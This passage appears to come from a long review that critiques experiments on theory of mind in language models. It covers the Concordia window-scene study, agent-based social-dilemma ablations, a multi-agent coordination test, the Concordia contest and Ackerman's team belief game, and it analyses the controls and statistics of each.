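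The finding that "second-order" tasks were no harder than "first-order" ones therefore means that the model did about as badly when it had to consider only the listener's knowledge as when it also had information about the speaker's. It doesn't show that the model coped equally with shallow and deep nesting of beliefs.

### Choosing an action

In the first phase, the program gives the model one character's memories and observations and asks which of four actions that character is likely to take next. The options come from the different versions of the scene, so an action that is right in one version can be wrong in another. As usual in Concordia, each character gets a separate call to the model, so the listener's call doesn't include the speaker's private memory.

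Lombardi and Lenci used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o, on 22 November 2024. They chose it because Concordia did not yet work with open models and because it had done well on other theory-of-mind tests. Their abstract and introduction call the model GPT-4, which could mislead readers into thinking they tested OpenAI's largest model at the time.

Lombardi and Lenci report that the model often chose the wrong action, with consistently low accuracy across tasks and types of remark. They found no clear pattern from one task to another and no significant difference between the tasks they call first-order and second-order. Stating the speaker's knowledge in the listener's memory therefore brought no evident improvement.

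The score counts what the listener tried to do, so mistakes by the game master could not have lowered it.

### From actions to effects

The second phase tests the simulation itself. The game master receives both characters' actions and a summary of each one's situation, writes intermediate reasoning, and produces an event statement. Direct Effect Externality, the added component that decides whom an event affects, then lists known and unknown effects separately, so it can record an effect that a character hasn't noticed. Lombardi and Lenci included it to check that the consequences of an action fit the action and the characters' beliefs and desires, which the game master has in its memory.

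They then gave GPT-4o-mini the original scenario, the attempted action and the effects, and asked it to rate how well these fitted together. The model scored social understanding, appropriateness, insight, completeness and fit with the attempted action from 1 to 5, then combined the scores into one rating. Two expert annotators checked the ratings. The highest average rating was only 2.11 out of 5.

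One reason for the low ratings is that the game master lost information when it summarised. In one example, its reasoning included a character's belief that someone had noticed his sister, but it left this belief out when it condensed observations and actions into an event statement. Lombardi and Lenci say that the model sometimes seemed to rely only on the most recent part of the text, and that the resulting effects could be completely incoherent with the original scene.

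They also observe that the model was better at judging effects than at producing them, since its ratings agreed fairly well with the annotators'. They suggest that judging resembles familiar pattern recognition, while producing an effect requires causal reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the model was given the original scenario when it judged effects, but worked partly from an event statement when it produced them, and that statement could have left out the relevant belief. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by generating the effects directly from the full scenario. If the effects were still incoherent, the event statement would not be the cause.

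The meaning of the 2.11 average depends on whether it includes the ratings of 0 that the model had to give when an action had no effect on a character. Lombardi and Lenci report the frequency of these cases separately and describe the average as being on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests that they left the zeros out. If they included them, the average could come from ratings of 4 in about half of the cases and 0 in the rest, which would be a much less damning result.

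We can't use this phase to test whether the listener uses the speaker's belief, because the game master has access to both characters' beliefs. The phase matters more in longer simulations, where characters receive event statements as observations. A detail lost in a summary may then be missing from a character's memory when the character needs it.

### Did the listener fail to use a belief?

Lombardi and Lenci conclude that GPT-4 "frequently fails to select actions based on belief attribution" and that a detailed simulated setting is not enough to bring out abilities resembling theory of mind. They say the results "lend support to the memorization hypothesis", the idea that language models may exploit statistical patterns in their training text instead of reasoning about beliefs and desires. They suggest that such patterns may also explain the successes other researchers have reported on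 false-belief tests.

The problem with this conclusion is that a listener can choose correctly in Tasks 1 to 3 using only its own knowledge. If it knows that the handle is broken, it should say so, and if it doesn't, it should try the window. The speaker's knowledge doesn't change the expected action, and the listener has no information about what the speaker knows, apart from whatever the question suggests. The same rule works in Task 4. The table below gives the percentage of correct choices that several simple strategies would produce in the window scene, assuming that each of the three expected actions is a separate option.

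| How the listener chooses | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the speaker's belief when its memory includes it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Uses only its own knowledge and assumes a request | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Always says the window can't be opened | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Always tries to open the window | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
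| Guesses among the four options | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A listener with no theory of mind could average 80%, so low accuracy in every task points to a more basic problem than a failure to attribute beliefs. Perhaps the model did not use the listener's own memory, misunderstood the remark, or found more than one of the four actions reasonable. Any of these would also lower the scores in Tasks 4 and 5, so failure in those harder tasks is weak evidence about theory of mind until we know that the model can do the easier ones. Similarly, if a child in the Sally-and-Anne test could not say where the marble was now, we wouldn't conclude much from her answer about where Sally will look.

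The experiment contains a partial check on this. The model chose actions for both the speaker and the listener, and Lombardi and Lenci say that the speaker's actions follow directly from the facts of the scene. If the model did well as the speaker but badly as the listener, that would suggest that it could use a character's memory and that the problem was specific to the listener. Lombardi and Lenci do not compare the two roles when they discuss their results.

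The results don't clearly favour memorization either. If the model had learned from its training text that people respond to "Can you open the window?" by opening the window, it would do well in Task 2 and badly in the other tasks, but Lombardi and Lenci found no such pattern. The memorization hypothesis could still hold if the model had learned different responses to different remarks. In some scenes the learned response might be to comply, in others to explain or to answer literally, and the successes and failures could average out across the tasks.

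We could test this by comparing the five versions of each scene. A model acting from habit should choose the same action in all five, while one that was guessing or confused should vary more. Overall accuracy can't distinguish between the two, but Lombardi and Lenci published the prompts and answers from every simulation, so another researcher could make the comparison.

### The comparison that isolates the speaker's belief

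Tasks 4 and 5 come closest to measuring whether the listener's action depends on the speaker's belief. In both, the listener knows that the handle is broken and has information about what the speaker knows. The speaker doesn't know about the handle in Task 4, but she does in Task 5. If the listener chooses the literal response more often in Task 5 than in Task 4, the difference in frequency is D for that action.

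Accuracy in the two tasks does not tell us what D is. Let a₄ and a₅ be the proportions of correct choices in Tasks 4 and 5. The rate of the literal response in Task 5 is a₅. In Task 4 that response is one of three wrong options, so its rate could be anything from zero to 1 − a₄. Therefore

a₄ + a₅ − 1 ≤ D ≤ a₅.

If accuracy were 40% in both tasks, for example, D could be anywhere from −20 to 40 percentage points. At the upper end, the listener would choose the literal response 40% of the time when the speaker knows the handle is broken and never when she doesn't, a difference nearly as large as Trott and Bergen found in people. At the lower end, the listener would wrongly choose the literal response more often when the speaker doesn't know. A chart of accuracy would show the same low values in both cases. To find D, we need to know how often the model chose each of the four actions in each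 task.

The window scene also has its own problem, because the correct replies in Tasks 4 and 5 are almost the same. In Task 5, the speaker wants to know whether the window will open despite the broken handle, and a natural answer is "No, it won't". In Task 4, the right response is to tell the speaker that the window can't be opened. Whether the model is correct may therefore depend heavily on the wording of the options. It would be better to measure whether the listener mentions the broken handle, a choice much like Anne's decision whether to tell Sally about the marble. The speaker doesn't know about the handle in Task 4 but does in Task 5, so a listener who takes the speaker's belief into account should mention it more often in Task 4.

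"Can you open the window?" is also a conventional request. Trott and Bergen used "Could you …" in the paraphrase that represented an explicit request, because hardly anyone would mistake its meaning. A model that strongly tends to read this form as a request may still do so when both characters know about the handle. Such a failure to let the speaker's belief override the tendency is worth measuring, but a remark with a less settled meaning would be a fairer test.

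Tasks 4 and 5 also leave out part of what people do in this situation. Trott and Bergen distinguish working out what the speaker knows, for example by noticing that she was out of the room, from using that information to interpret her remark. In Tasks 4 and 5, the listener's memory already includes what the speaker knows, so the model only has to use it. In Tasks 1 to 3, the listener has almost nothing from which to infer it. No task presents the ordinary case, in which the listener has seen whether the speaker was there when the handle broke and must infer what she knows.

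Comparing Tasks 1 and 3 would provide a check on the experiment. They are meant to differ only in whether the speaker knows about the handle, which the listener has no access to, so the listener should make each choice about equally often in both. A large difference would suggest either that information had leaked into the listener's call or that chance, or the randomly chosen personalities, had a substantial effect. We could attribute a difference between Tasks 4 and 5 to the speaker's belief only if it were clearly larger than the difference between Tasks 1 and 3.

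### Missing comparisons

Lombardi and Lenci did not give the action test to people, so we don't know what a good score would be. The figures for Trott and Bergen's passages suggest that it might be well below 100%. Even when the speaker knew about the obstacle, readers chose the request about 30% of the time, and Jones and colleagues found that people were only 62% accurate. Those experiments had two possible answers instead of four, so the scores are not directly comparable. But if people disagree about what a remark means, a model that departs from the expected answer is not necessarily wrong.

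Lenci describes an earlier, related study with Lombardi in which 360 people, in twelve groups of 30, interpreted indirect and ironic remarks in stories that varied what the characters believed. They also tested a range of models up to GPT-4 on the same questions, with the original stories, with no story, and with a neutral story. If a model's interpretation is the same without the story, the beliefs in the story were not responsible for it. A similar control would be useful in Concordia. We could run the window scene without mentioning the handle to see which action the model tends to choose by default, and then measure how much the information about the handle changes that tendency.

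In *What Do You Mean?*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) draw much the same conclusion from written stories as they do from Concordia. They report that models sometimes identify what the speaker intends, but not by reasoning about beliefs. This agreement gives the conclusion some support, since a fault in Concordia could not explain failures on written stories. We still can't tell whether the simulated setting helped or hindered GPT-4o-mini, because the Concordia experiment did not also test the model on the same scenes as ordinary text.

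Such a condition matters because the first phase makes little use of the simulation. The listener receives a set of memories and answers one multiple-choice question. It can't look at the handle, ask what the speaker means or see how she reacts. Apart from the separate memories, the task is close to a reading question, so a poor score doesn't show that a model would do badly in a longer interaction, where it could correct a misunderstanding.

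The experiment also lacks a full-information control. Tasks 4 and 5 supply the speaker's knowledge, but the model must still interpret the remark and choose an action. If the listener's memory also stated what the speaker meant, for instance "Kyle is asking whether the window still opens", the model would only have to choose an action. If it still chose wrongly, its trouble would be with the options or the scene. If it now chose correctly, its earlier difficulty would have been in inferring the remark's meaning from the speaker's knowledge.

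That second step might fail for reasons unrelated to belief, because some models have had difficulty with indirect speech in general. In *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025), most models were significantly less accurate on indirect remarks than on direct ones. They mostly confused the two readings and seldom chose at random. Claude 3 Opus was the exception and did about 5.6 percentage points better on the indirect remarks. People also did slightly better on them. A similar breakdown of GPT-4o-mini's wrong actions would show whether it usually mistook requests for questions, mistook questions for requests, or chose actions that fitted neither.

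In the later paper *ToM in LLM is not ToM, but a Pragmatic Effect*, Lombardi and Lenci (2026) trained versions of Llama 3 8B on material about either implied meaning or theory of mind, then trained them further on preferred answers, to see what each kind of training contributes. They conclude that what looks like theory of mind in language models is an effect of handling implied meaning. The Concordia experiment could not separate the two abilities in this way, since a correct choice in Task 5 requires both.

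The number of scenes of each type is also uncertain. Lombardi and Lenci give 40 scenes for each task and eight for each type of remark, which would make five types. But they list seven types, and their chart of results has eight categories because it shows the requests from Trott and Bergen separately. If the 40 scenes were divided equally among eight categories, each would have five, and one scene would change a category's score by 20 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for eight scenes. With so few scenes, one category could score higher than another by chance. Even a percentage based on all 40 scenes is uncertain by up to about 15 points in either direction.

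Combining the categories gives a larger sample but could hide real differences between them. The study of children with autism that Trott and Bergen cite suggests that irony may depend more on theory of mind than requests do. If a model handled requests well but failed on sarcasm, an average over both wouldn't show how it did on either.

Lombardi and Lenci acknowledge several limitations. They tested one model, relied heavily on its ratings of its own output, had only two annotators, and used existing Concordia components instead of building tools for theory of mind. They also examined only the model's output, not its internal workings, which limits the broader claim about reasoning. According to Lenci, an agent with theory of mind must represent beliefs as beliefs, represent that people can have different beliefs about the same thing, reason from these representations, and use the results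 to interpret and produce speech. An experiment on choices can give evidence about the last of these abilities, but only indirect evidence about what a model represents.

GPT-4o-mini is also two years old, and the team game discussed later provides evidence about newer models. The experiment would be worth repeating on them with a few changes. The listener would see the handle break while the speaker was either in the room or outside it, and would then hear a remark such as "It's stuffy in here". The two versions would otherwise be identical. We would count how often the listener mentions the handle, ask it separately what the speaker knows without storing the question in its memory, and give the same scenes to people. A third version would state that the speaker doesn't know about the handle and wants the window open. If the model mentioned the handle in that version but not when it had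 only seen the speaker leave the room, we could be much more confident that its problem was working out what she believed or meant.

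## Social dilemmas with and without a mental-state component

Lombardi and Lenci kept the listener the same and varied what the speaker knew. Concordia also allows the opposite experiment, keeping the world the same and varying the agent. The agent runs once with a component that prompts it to consider what the other characters are like or what they think, and once without that component. Researchers call this removal an ablation. Most of these experiments use games in which the players' interests partly conflict.

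### A small example of a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. The public goods game is a standard example. Four players each receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally, so a player who contributes cᵢ points ends the round with

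10 − cᵢ + ½(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄).

Each point contributed costs the player one point and brings back half a point.

| What the other three players do | Payoff for contributing 10 | Payoff for contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 10 | 20 | 25 |
| All contribute 0 | 5 | 10 |

In a single round, a selfish player should keep everything regardless of who the partners are. The basic game therefore fails the check that Riemer and colleagues apply to their own games, which requires the best move to change with the partner. Other people's beliefs matter to a selfish player only when they affect how others treat that player later, for example through reputation.

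### Trusting someone who punishes selfishness

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) used Concordia to reproduce two experiments originally run on people. All their agents ran on GPT-4o. The simplest agent summarised what it had observed, described its situation and thought step by step before deciding. The researchers then added components, including a persona (an invented person with a job, a background and personality traits) and a theory-of-mind component, which prompts the model to consider what kind of person the other player is and how they might respond. They treated an agent as validated if it showed the same effect as people, in the same direction and at a statistically significant level.

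The first experiment comes from a 2016 study by Jordan and colleagues. A player called the Signaller watches a Helper with $10 give nothing to someone else. The Signaller can pay $2 to take $6 away from the Helper. A newcomer, the Chooser, learns what the Signaller did and decides how much money to send the Signaller. The experimenter triples that amount, and the Signaller decides how much to return. In the human study, Choosers sent more to Signallers who had punished the Helper, and those Signallers returned more.

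Without personas, every agent punished the Helper, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. The table gives the average percentages that people and agents with personas sent and returned.

| Players | Sent to punishers | Sent to non-punishers | Returned by punishers | Returned by non-punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.9 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 36.9 |
| Persona only | 48.5 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 48.9 |
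| Persona and theory of mind | 50.0 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |

Only one of the two findings supports Cross and colleagues' conclusion that both components are essential, since punishers returned about 10 points more with or without the theory-of-mind component. The persona prompt for this game includes a "cooperation tendency", so a single description could lead an agent both to punish selfishness and to return money.

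For the Choosers, the theory-of-mind component seems to matter, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. The gap between punishers and non-punishers was highly significant with the component (p < 0.001) and not significant without it (p = 0.90), but the component's effect is the difference between those two gaps. Based on the published standard errors, the component widened the gap by 8.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 16.6. The interval is wide partly because Cross and colleagues ran 400 simulations with the component and only 100 without it.

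With the component, Choosers sent punishers only 1.5 points more but sent non-punishers 7 points less, so a general push towards generosity can't explain this result. It is harder to rule out a simpler explanation, that the component's prompt just drew attention to whether the Signaller punished. The prompt tells the agent to consider the other player's "past actions", and the only one the Chooser knows about is the decision to punish or not. A Chooser could then follow a rule such as "trust people who punish selfishness" without considering what the Signaller believes.

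The standard for validation is also fairly easy to meet, because it is easy to run many simulations, and with enough of them even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant. The agents also varied much less than people did. Their gap of 9 points was smaller than the human gap of 16.5, but it was larger relative to the spread of the amounts sent, at about 0.6 standard deviations compared with 0.4 for people.

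Cross and colleagues then added a condition that was not in the original study, in which they told Signallers that the Chooser would never learn whether they had punished the Helper. The punishment rate fell from 64.8% to 48.9%. Cross and colleagues attribute the drop to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to moral motives. The claim about moral motives is doubtful when applied to people, because GPT-4o without a persona punished every time, so much of the private punishment could be the model's default.

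This is the closest the study comes to measuring D, because the two conditions differ in what another player will know. But Cross and colleagues report it only for agents with the theory-of-mind component, so we can't tell whether the component was responsible or whether GPT-4o would have taken the Chooser's knowledge into account without it.

### Gossip and exclusion

The second experiment, from a 2014 study by Feinberg and colleagues, uses the public goods game. Players play six rounds, with new partners each time. In the gossip condition, they can send an anonymous note about a member of their group to that person's next partners. In the ostracism condition, they can also vote to exclude someone after reading the notes, and anyone who receives two or more votes misses the round and earns nothing. When someone is excluded, the fund grows by half instead of doubling, so each point contributed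 by the remaining three players still returns half a point to each of them.

The table shows the average total contribution over six rounds, out of a possible 60 points.

| Players | Basic game | Gossip | Gossip and ostracism |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.5 | 29.8 | 42.9 |
| Neither persona nor theory of mind | 24.5 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Persona only | 29.6 | 32.7 | 33.3 |
| Persona and theory of mind | 27.4 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
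| Persona, theory of mind and strategy | 12.5 | 30.4 | 35.8 |
| Persona, theory of mind and emotion | 29.1 | 36.8 | 34.6 |

Cross and colleagues looked for six patterns from the human data: the three differences between conditions, and a trend over the rounds in each condition. People's contributions fell over the rounds in the basic and gossip games but rose when they could exclude others. Agents with a persona and the theory-of-mind component reproduced three of the six patterns. Adding a strategy component raised this to five, with the only mismatch in the gossip game, where contributions stayed level instead of falling. But the strategy prompt includes the instruction to "focus on selfishly maximizing your own earnings", so we would expect agents to contribute much less in the basic game, as they did. Adding an emotion component, in which agents were asked how they felt, did not improve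 the match.

Cross and colleagues' figures cast doubt on their claim that removing the persona or the theory-of-mind component confirmed the importance of both. Gossip raised contributions by 8.2 points in agents with both components, by 3.1 in agents with only a persona, and by 7.4 in agents with neither. Agents with neither also reproduced the same three patterns as agents with both.

Agents therefore didn't need the theory-of-mind component to respond to gossip. It made a difference only once they had personas. Perhaps a persona draws the model's attention away from the situation, and the component draws it back. If so, the same component could look essential in one agent and useless in another.

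Another risk is that researchers add components until the results match, much as Matyas and colleagues adjusted their scenes. Cross and colleagues partly guarded against this by retesting the agent with the strategy component in the first experiment, where it still sent punishers 8.4 points more than non-punishers. They then used this agent to predict the effect of letting players talk before each round. Contributions rose from 35.8 to 38.2, and the increase was particularly clear in the first round. They suggest testing this prediction, and the one about private punishment, on people.

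### The same component in different models

Cross and colleagues used a single model, while Kostka and Chudziak (2026) compared five in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their simulation, three agents each deliver one resource (food, medicine or security) to the districts of a small city. Each district starts with 100 health points and loses 5 or 10 a turn when supplies run low. Each agent has up to seven turns, and the score is the districts' average health at the end. The agents share this goal, so the task tests coordination and is not a social dilemma.

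Kostka and Chudziak ran each model with neither of two modules, with each one alone, and with both. The first module prompts the agent to predict the plans and actions of the others. The second prompts it to write down its own view of the city, which a logic program checks for contradictions. If the program finds any, the agent can revise its account, with up to three attempts in all.

The module about others did not help every model. GPT-4o scored highly in all four versions, which left little room for improvement, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest scores but improved with both modules. Llama did best with only the module about others and worse with both. GPT-4o-mini's results fluctuated. Kostka and Chudziak report that weaker models often predicted the other agents' actions wrongly and then coordinated badly. They give the scores only in a chart with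 confidence intervals and did not run significance tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The second module is a useful control because it also makes the agent write more, but about the city instead of the other agents. If Llama had benefited only from extra writing, either module should have helped. But Llama did worst in the versions without the module about others, which suggests that the content mattered. The comparison is imperfect because only the second module came with a logic checker and further attempts. The agents also announced their planned actions in shared messages, which left less for the module about others to predict.

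*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that agents coordinate worse when the depth of their reasoning about each other is mismatched, which is another reason why such a module might do harm. A lower score with the module therefore doesn't prove that the model reasons badly about others, since the depth of its reasoning may just be mismatched with its partner's.

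### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest compared whole agents instead of single components. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 25 teams submitted final agents, all running on Google's Gemma 2 9B so that no team could win by using a better model. The participants in the scenarios had both shared and conflicting interests. Merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance, and reality-show contestants played a series of dilemmas.

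The organisers wanted to know whether agents could cooperate in new scenarios and with unfamiliar partners. In "resident" runs, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group and met a few outsiders. In "visitor" runs, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the group's existing behaviour.

Scores were fairly low, averaging 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the theoretical minimum and 1 the maximum. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline. The average agent lost 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

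The ranking doesn't show that reasoning about minds was decisive. Two agents whose teams described them as using theory of mind came third and tenth in the main evaluation. Another agent, which chose the action with the smallest expected loss, came fifth, then finished ahead of the third-placed agent when the finalists played one another. The leader of the main evaluation came last in that final by the organisers' main rating, below the baseline, so an agent's success also depended heavily on its partners.

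These agents differed in many ways, so we cannot tell from an overall score which difference mattered. A merchant might do well at haggling by working out what the seller believes the fruit is worth, or by making moderate offers to everyone. Most of the scenarios were designed to reward cooperation, so an agent that was always willing to cooperate could do well without considering its partner's beliefs. Such willingness seems to be common, since the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly".

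We could measure D here by comparing how often the merchant opens with a high offer after learning that the seller expects another buyer soon and after learning that the seller expects nobody else. The seller's behaviour and the real number of buyers would be the same in both cases.

### What else could explain an improvement

When a theory-of-mind component helps, the same model writes the component's text and chooses the action. In Cross and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4o could judge a Signaller's character when asked and could use that judgment once it was in the prompt. Agents with only a persona were not asked, and they sent punishers 0.5 points more than non-punishers (95% interval roughly −7 to 8). The ablation is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o didn't use the information unprompted than that it did. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' stories, where reminders improved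 GPT-4o's predictions.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) found a similar divide in a persuasion game. OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than people when it was given the other player's mental states, but worse than people when it had to discover them through conversation.

Extra computation might also explain an improvement, because the theory-of-mind component makes the model write more before it acts. Cross and colleagues' agents all thought step by step before deciding, so those without the component also did some reasoning. But in the first experiment, the strategy and emotion components were added only to agents that had the theory-of-mind component. Testing an agent with only a persona and the emotion component would have shown whether another question of similar length had the same effect.

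More reasoning doesn't always make agents more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less in public goods games. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), which used four social dilemmas, asking agents to write out their reasoning worsened the breakdown of cooperation. An agent with a theory-of-mind component may also reason more than one with nothing in its place, so comparing the two could overstate or understate the value of thinking about others.

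*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) included more of the necessary comparisons. Its agents played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Agents decided without written reasoning, after thinking step by step, or after reasoning about their own mind, the other player's, or both. The researchers also told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and measured how far its choices were from those expected of a person with that disposition.

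Proposers who reasoned about the other player were 0.16 points closer to the expected behaviour than those who thought step by step. But proposers who wrote no reasoning were also 0.14 points closer than the step-by-step group, so most of the improvement didn't come from thinking about the other player. The evidence for theory of mind was stronger among responders, whose accepted offers were closest to expectations when they reasoned about both minds. However, most effects of reasoning method did not hold up in a further analysis that allowed for similarities between related games, while the effects of telling agents to be greedy, fair or selfless largely did. An instruction about character can therefore change behaviour more reliably than an instruction to think about minds, and a component that implicitly encourages fairness could easily be mistaken for one that improves theory of mind.

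Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, came closer to separating extra reasoning from reasoning about knowledge. Two copies of a model try to choose the same word without communicating. In one example, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's job, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the tailor knows the other's job, the tailor should choose "scalpel", the word the surgeon is likely to pick. For the tailor, only the surgeon's knowledge differs between the two versions, so the change in the tailor's choice measures D.

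Rocca and colleagues asked models to answer directly, to think step by step, or to think about what the other player knew. In the first two versions of the game, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected words almost every time with all three instructions, although the prompt did state what the other player knew. In a third version, neither player knew the other's job, and the expected answer was "bicycle", the word unrelated to either job. Gemini struggled here unless the prompt told it to consider the other player's knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning was not enough, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. The study is small, with ten scenarios that Gemini itself wrote, and it has no human comparison, so we don't know how many people would choose "bicycle".

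Cross and colleagues' first experiment could use similar controls. To test the Chooser, we would replace the theory-of-mind question with "List what the other player has done so far". If the Chooser still sent more to punishers, attention to past actions would be enough to explain the original result. To test the Signaller, we would repeat the public and private conditions with a persona but no theory-of-mind component. If the Signaller still punished more often when the Chooser would find out, that would be evidence that the model takes into account what another player knows, even without a component telling it to think about other people.

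## A team game where the right move depends on who knows what

In many of the social dilemmas above, a player could do well without considering anyone's beliefs. Christopher Ackerman's 2026 team game makes this much harder, because a move that earns points when a teammate is mistaken wastes them when the teammate is right. The model reads a short scene and chooses a move, with no component prompting it to think about the other players. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) had already used games to test whether models can act on knowledge of their own internal states, without relying on their self-reports. Both projects borrow from animal research, and the team game draws on studies of apes.

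### The rules and one pair of scenarios

The model is player A. A and B form the Blue team, and C and D form the Red team. Players start in a room with several containers, such as a bag, a box and a basket, each of which holds at most one object. Players in the room notice everything that happens there, while those outside notice only who enters and leaves. At the end of the scene, the prompt specifies which player will have to name the contents of which container.

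Before that player answers, A can ask any player what is in one container, tell any player what is in one, or pass. A's team loses half a point if A asks or tells, and nothing if A passes. If the player answers correctly, that player's team gains one point. Players may lie.

In one scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves the room. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. A sees all this and learns that B will have to say what is in the bag. B still thinks the apple is there, so if A passes, B will answer wrongly and Blue will get nothing. If A tells B about the ball, B will answer correctly and Blue will gain half a point after the deduction for the message.

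For the matching true-belief version, we can move B's departure to the end of the scene, after B has watched D swap the objects. The ball is in the bag and B is outside, as before, but B will now get the answer right without help, so telling B would only lose half a point.

| What B believes is in the bag | Blue's points if A passes | Blue's points if A tells B about the ball |
|---|---|---|
| The apple (false) | 0 | ½ |
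| The ball (true) | 1 | ½ |

More generally, if B has a probability q of answering correctly without help, passing is worth q points on average and telling is worth 1 − ½ = ½, as long as B believes A. A should therefore tell B only when q is below ½. In this pair, q is close to 0 or close to 1, so there is little doubt about the right move.

The scene is a fixed script with no game master, so no one can accidentally tell B about the ball, but A's move also cannot change what happens next. The script includes only what A perceives, so the model can have less information than the other players.

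### Four comparisons

Ackerman arranged the scenarios into four main conditions, each comparing situations that call for different moves.

| Condition | Situations compared | Right moves |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | A must answer, and has either stayed in the room or left while others stayed | Pass if A stayed; ask the teammate if A left |
| Teammate's knowledge | B must answer, and either knows what is in the container or has a false belief about it | Pass if B knows; tell B if B is mistaken |
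| True versus false belief | B must answer from outside the room, and B's belief is either still correct or out of date | Pass if B is right; tell B if B is mistaken |
| Teammate versus opponent | Information would help either a teammate or an opponent | Ask or tell the teammate; pass or lie when an opponent must answer |

He tested 28 models on 26 scenarios, showing each scenario ten times, and also gave the tasks to ten people. To check how unfamiliar the game was, he searched four public collections of training text, totaling about 4.6 trillion tokens, for distinctive phrases from the prompts. "Players start inside a room" never appeared, while "leaves the room" appeared more than 300,000 times. The companies' private training data could still include something similar.

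### Playing without written reasoning

Ackerman first had the models reply with only a move. He reports that models released before mid-2025 failed all the tasks, while newer ones tracked what other players knew as well as humans did. No model succeeded at the task that required tracking its own knowledge.

The scores of seven of the more capable models, all tested without written reasoning, are less even. The table gives their percentage of correct moves in three of the four conditions.

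| Model | Teammate's knowledge | True versus false belief | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 98.3 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 60.0 |

Only GPT-5.2-chat reliably distinguished a teammate with a true belief from one with a false belief. The average for that condition is 64.3%, but only GPT-4o scored close to it. The other six scored between 53% and 63%, and with 60 runs each, such scores are hard to distinguish from the 50% a model would get by telling B every time.

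Each model's trials had equal numbers of true and false beliefs, so accuracy is again ½(1 + D) if the model always either tells B or passes. D is about 97 percentage points for GPT-5.2-chat and 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' main weakness was telling teammates things they already knew. If Opus told every mistaken teammate about the change, its 60% score means it also told 80% of the teammates who needed no help.

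Opus may have scored 98.3% on the teammate's knowledge but only 60% here because it used the rule "inform anyone who has left", the shortcut described earlier for Anne and Sally. In the first condition, the teammate who knows the answer is in the room and the mistaken one is outside, so the rule gets every case right. In the true-versus-false condition, B is outside in both versions, so the rule scores exactly 50%. Most of the models come close enough to this pattern to cast doubt on their good scores in the first condition. The rule would also explain how GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90% there even though it belongs to the generation that Ackerman says failed.

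GPT-5.2-chat must have used something better than this rule, but it may still not have used B's belief. In Ackerman's printed example of a true belief, someone puts an orange in the bag, B leaves, and nobody moves anything. The rule "Tell B if the contents of the bag have changed" would give the right move both there and in the apple scenario. That rule would fail in the version above where B watches the swap, because B already knows the contents have changed.

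Newer models also over-share in a more practical setting. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 33 commercial models could divide information among a team of AI agents so that each agent got only what its job required. On average, the models got every agent's information right in 17.2% of attempts, and the best model, GPT-5.5, did so in 62.0%. When assigning pieces of information to agents, the models gave out about 2.2 unneeded pieces per scenario. But they also often left out shared background that agents needed, so they were not simply telling every agent everything. The task also concerns what agents need for their jobs, which is related to but different from what they believe.

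### Two controls

A wrong move could come from misunderstanding the rules, losing track of the objects or failing to work out what B believes. Ackerman ran two more versions of the game to find out which.

In the first, a full-information control, he replaced the scene with a list of what each player knew or believed. For the apple scenario, the models would read that A knows the bag contains a ball and that B believes it contains an apple. The rules, points and possible moves stayed the same. Average accuracy on true versus false belief rose from 64.3% to 97.4%. Of the six models that had scored near chance, four now got every case right, GPT-4o scored 98.3% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 83.3%. These models evidently understood the rules well enough to choose the right move when told what each player knew or believed.

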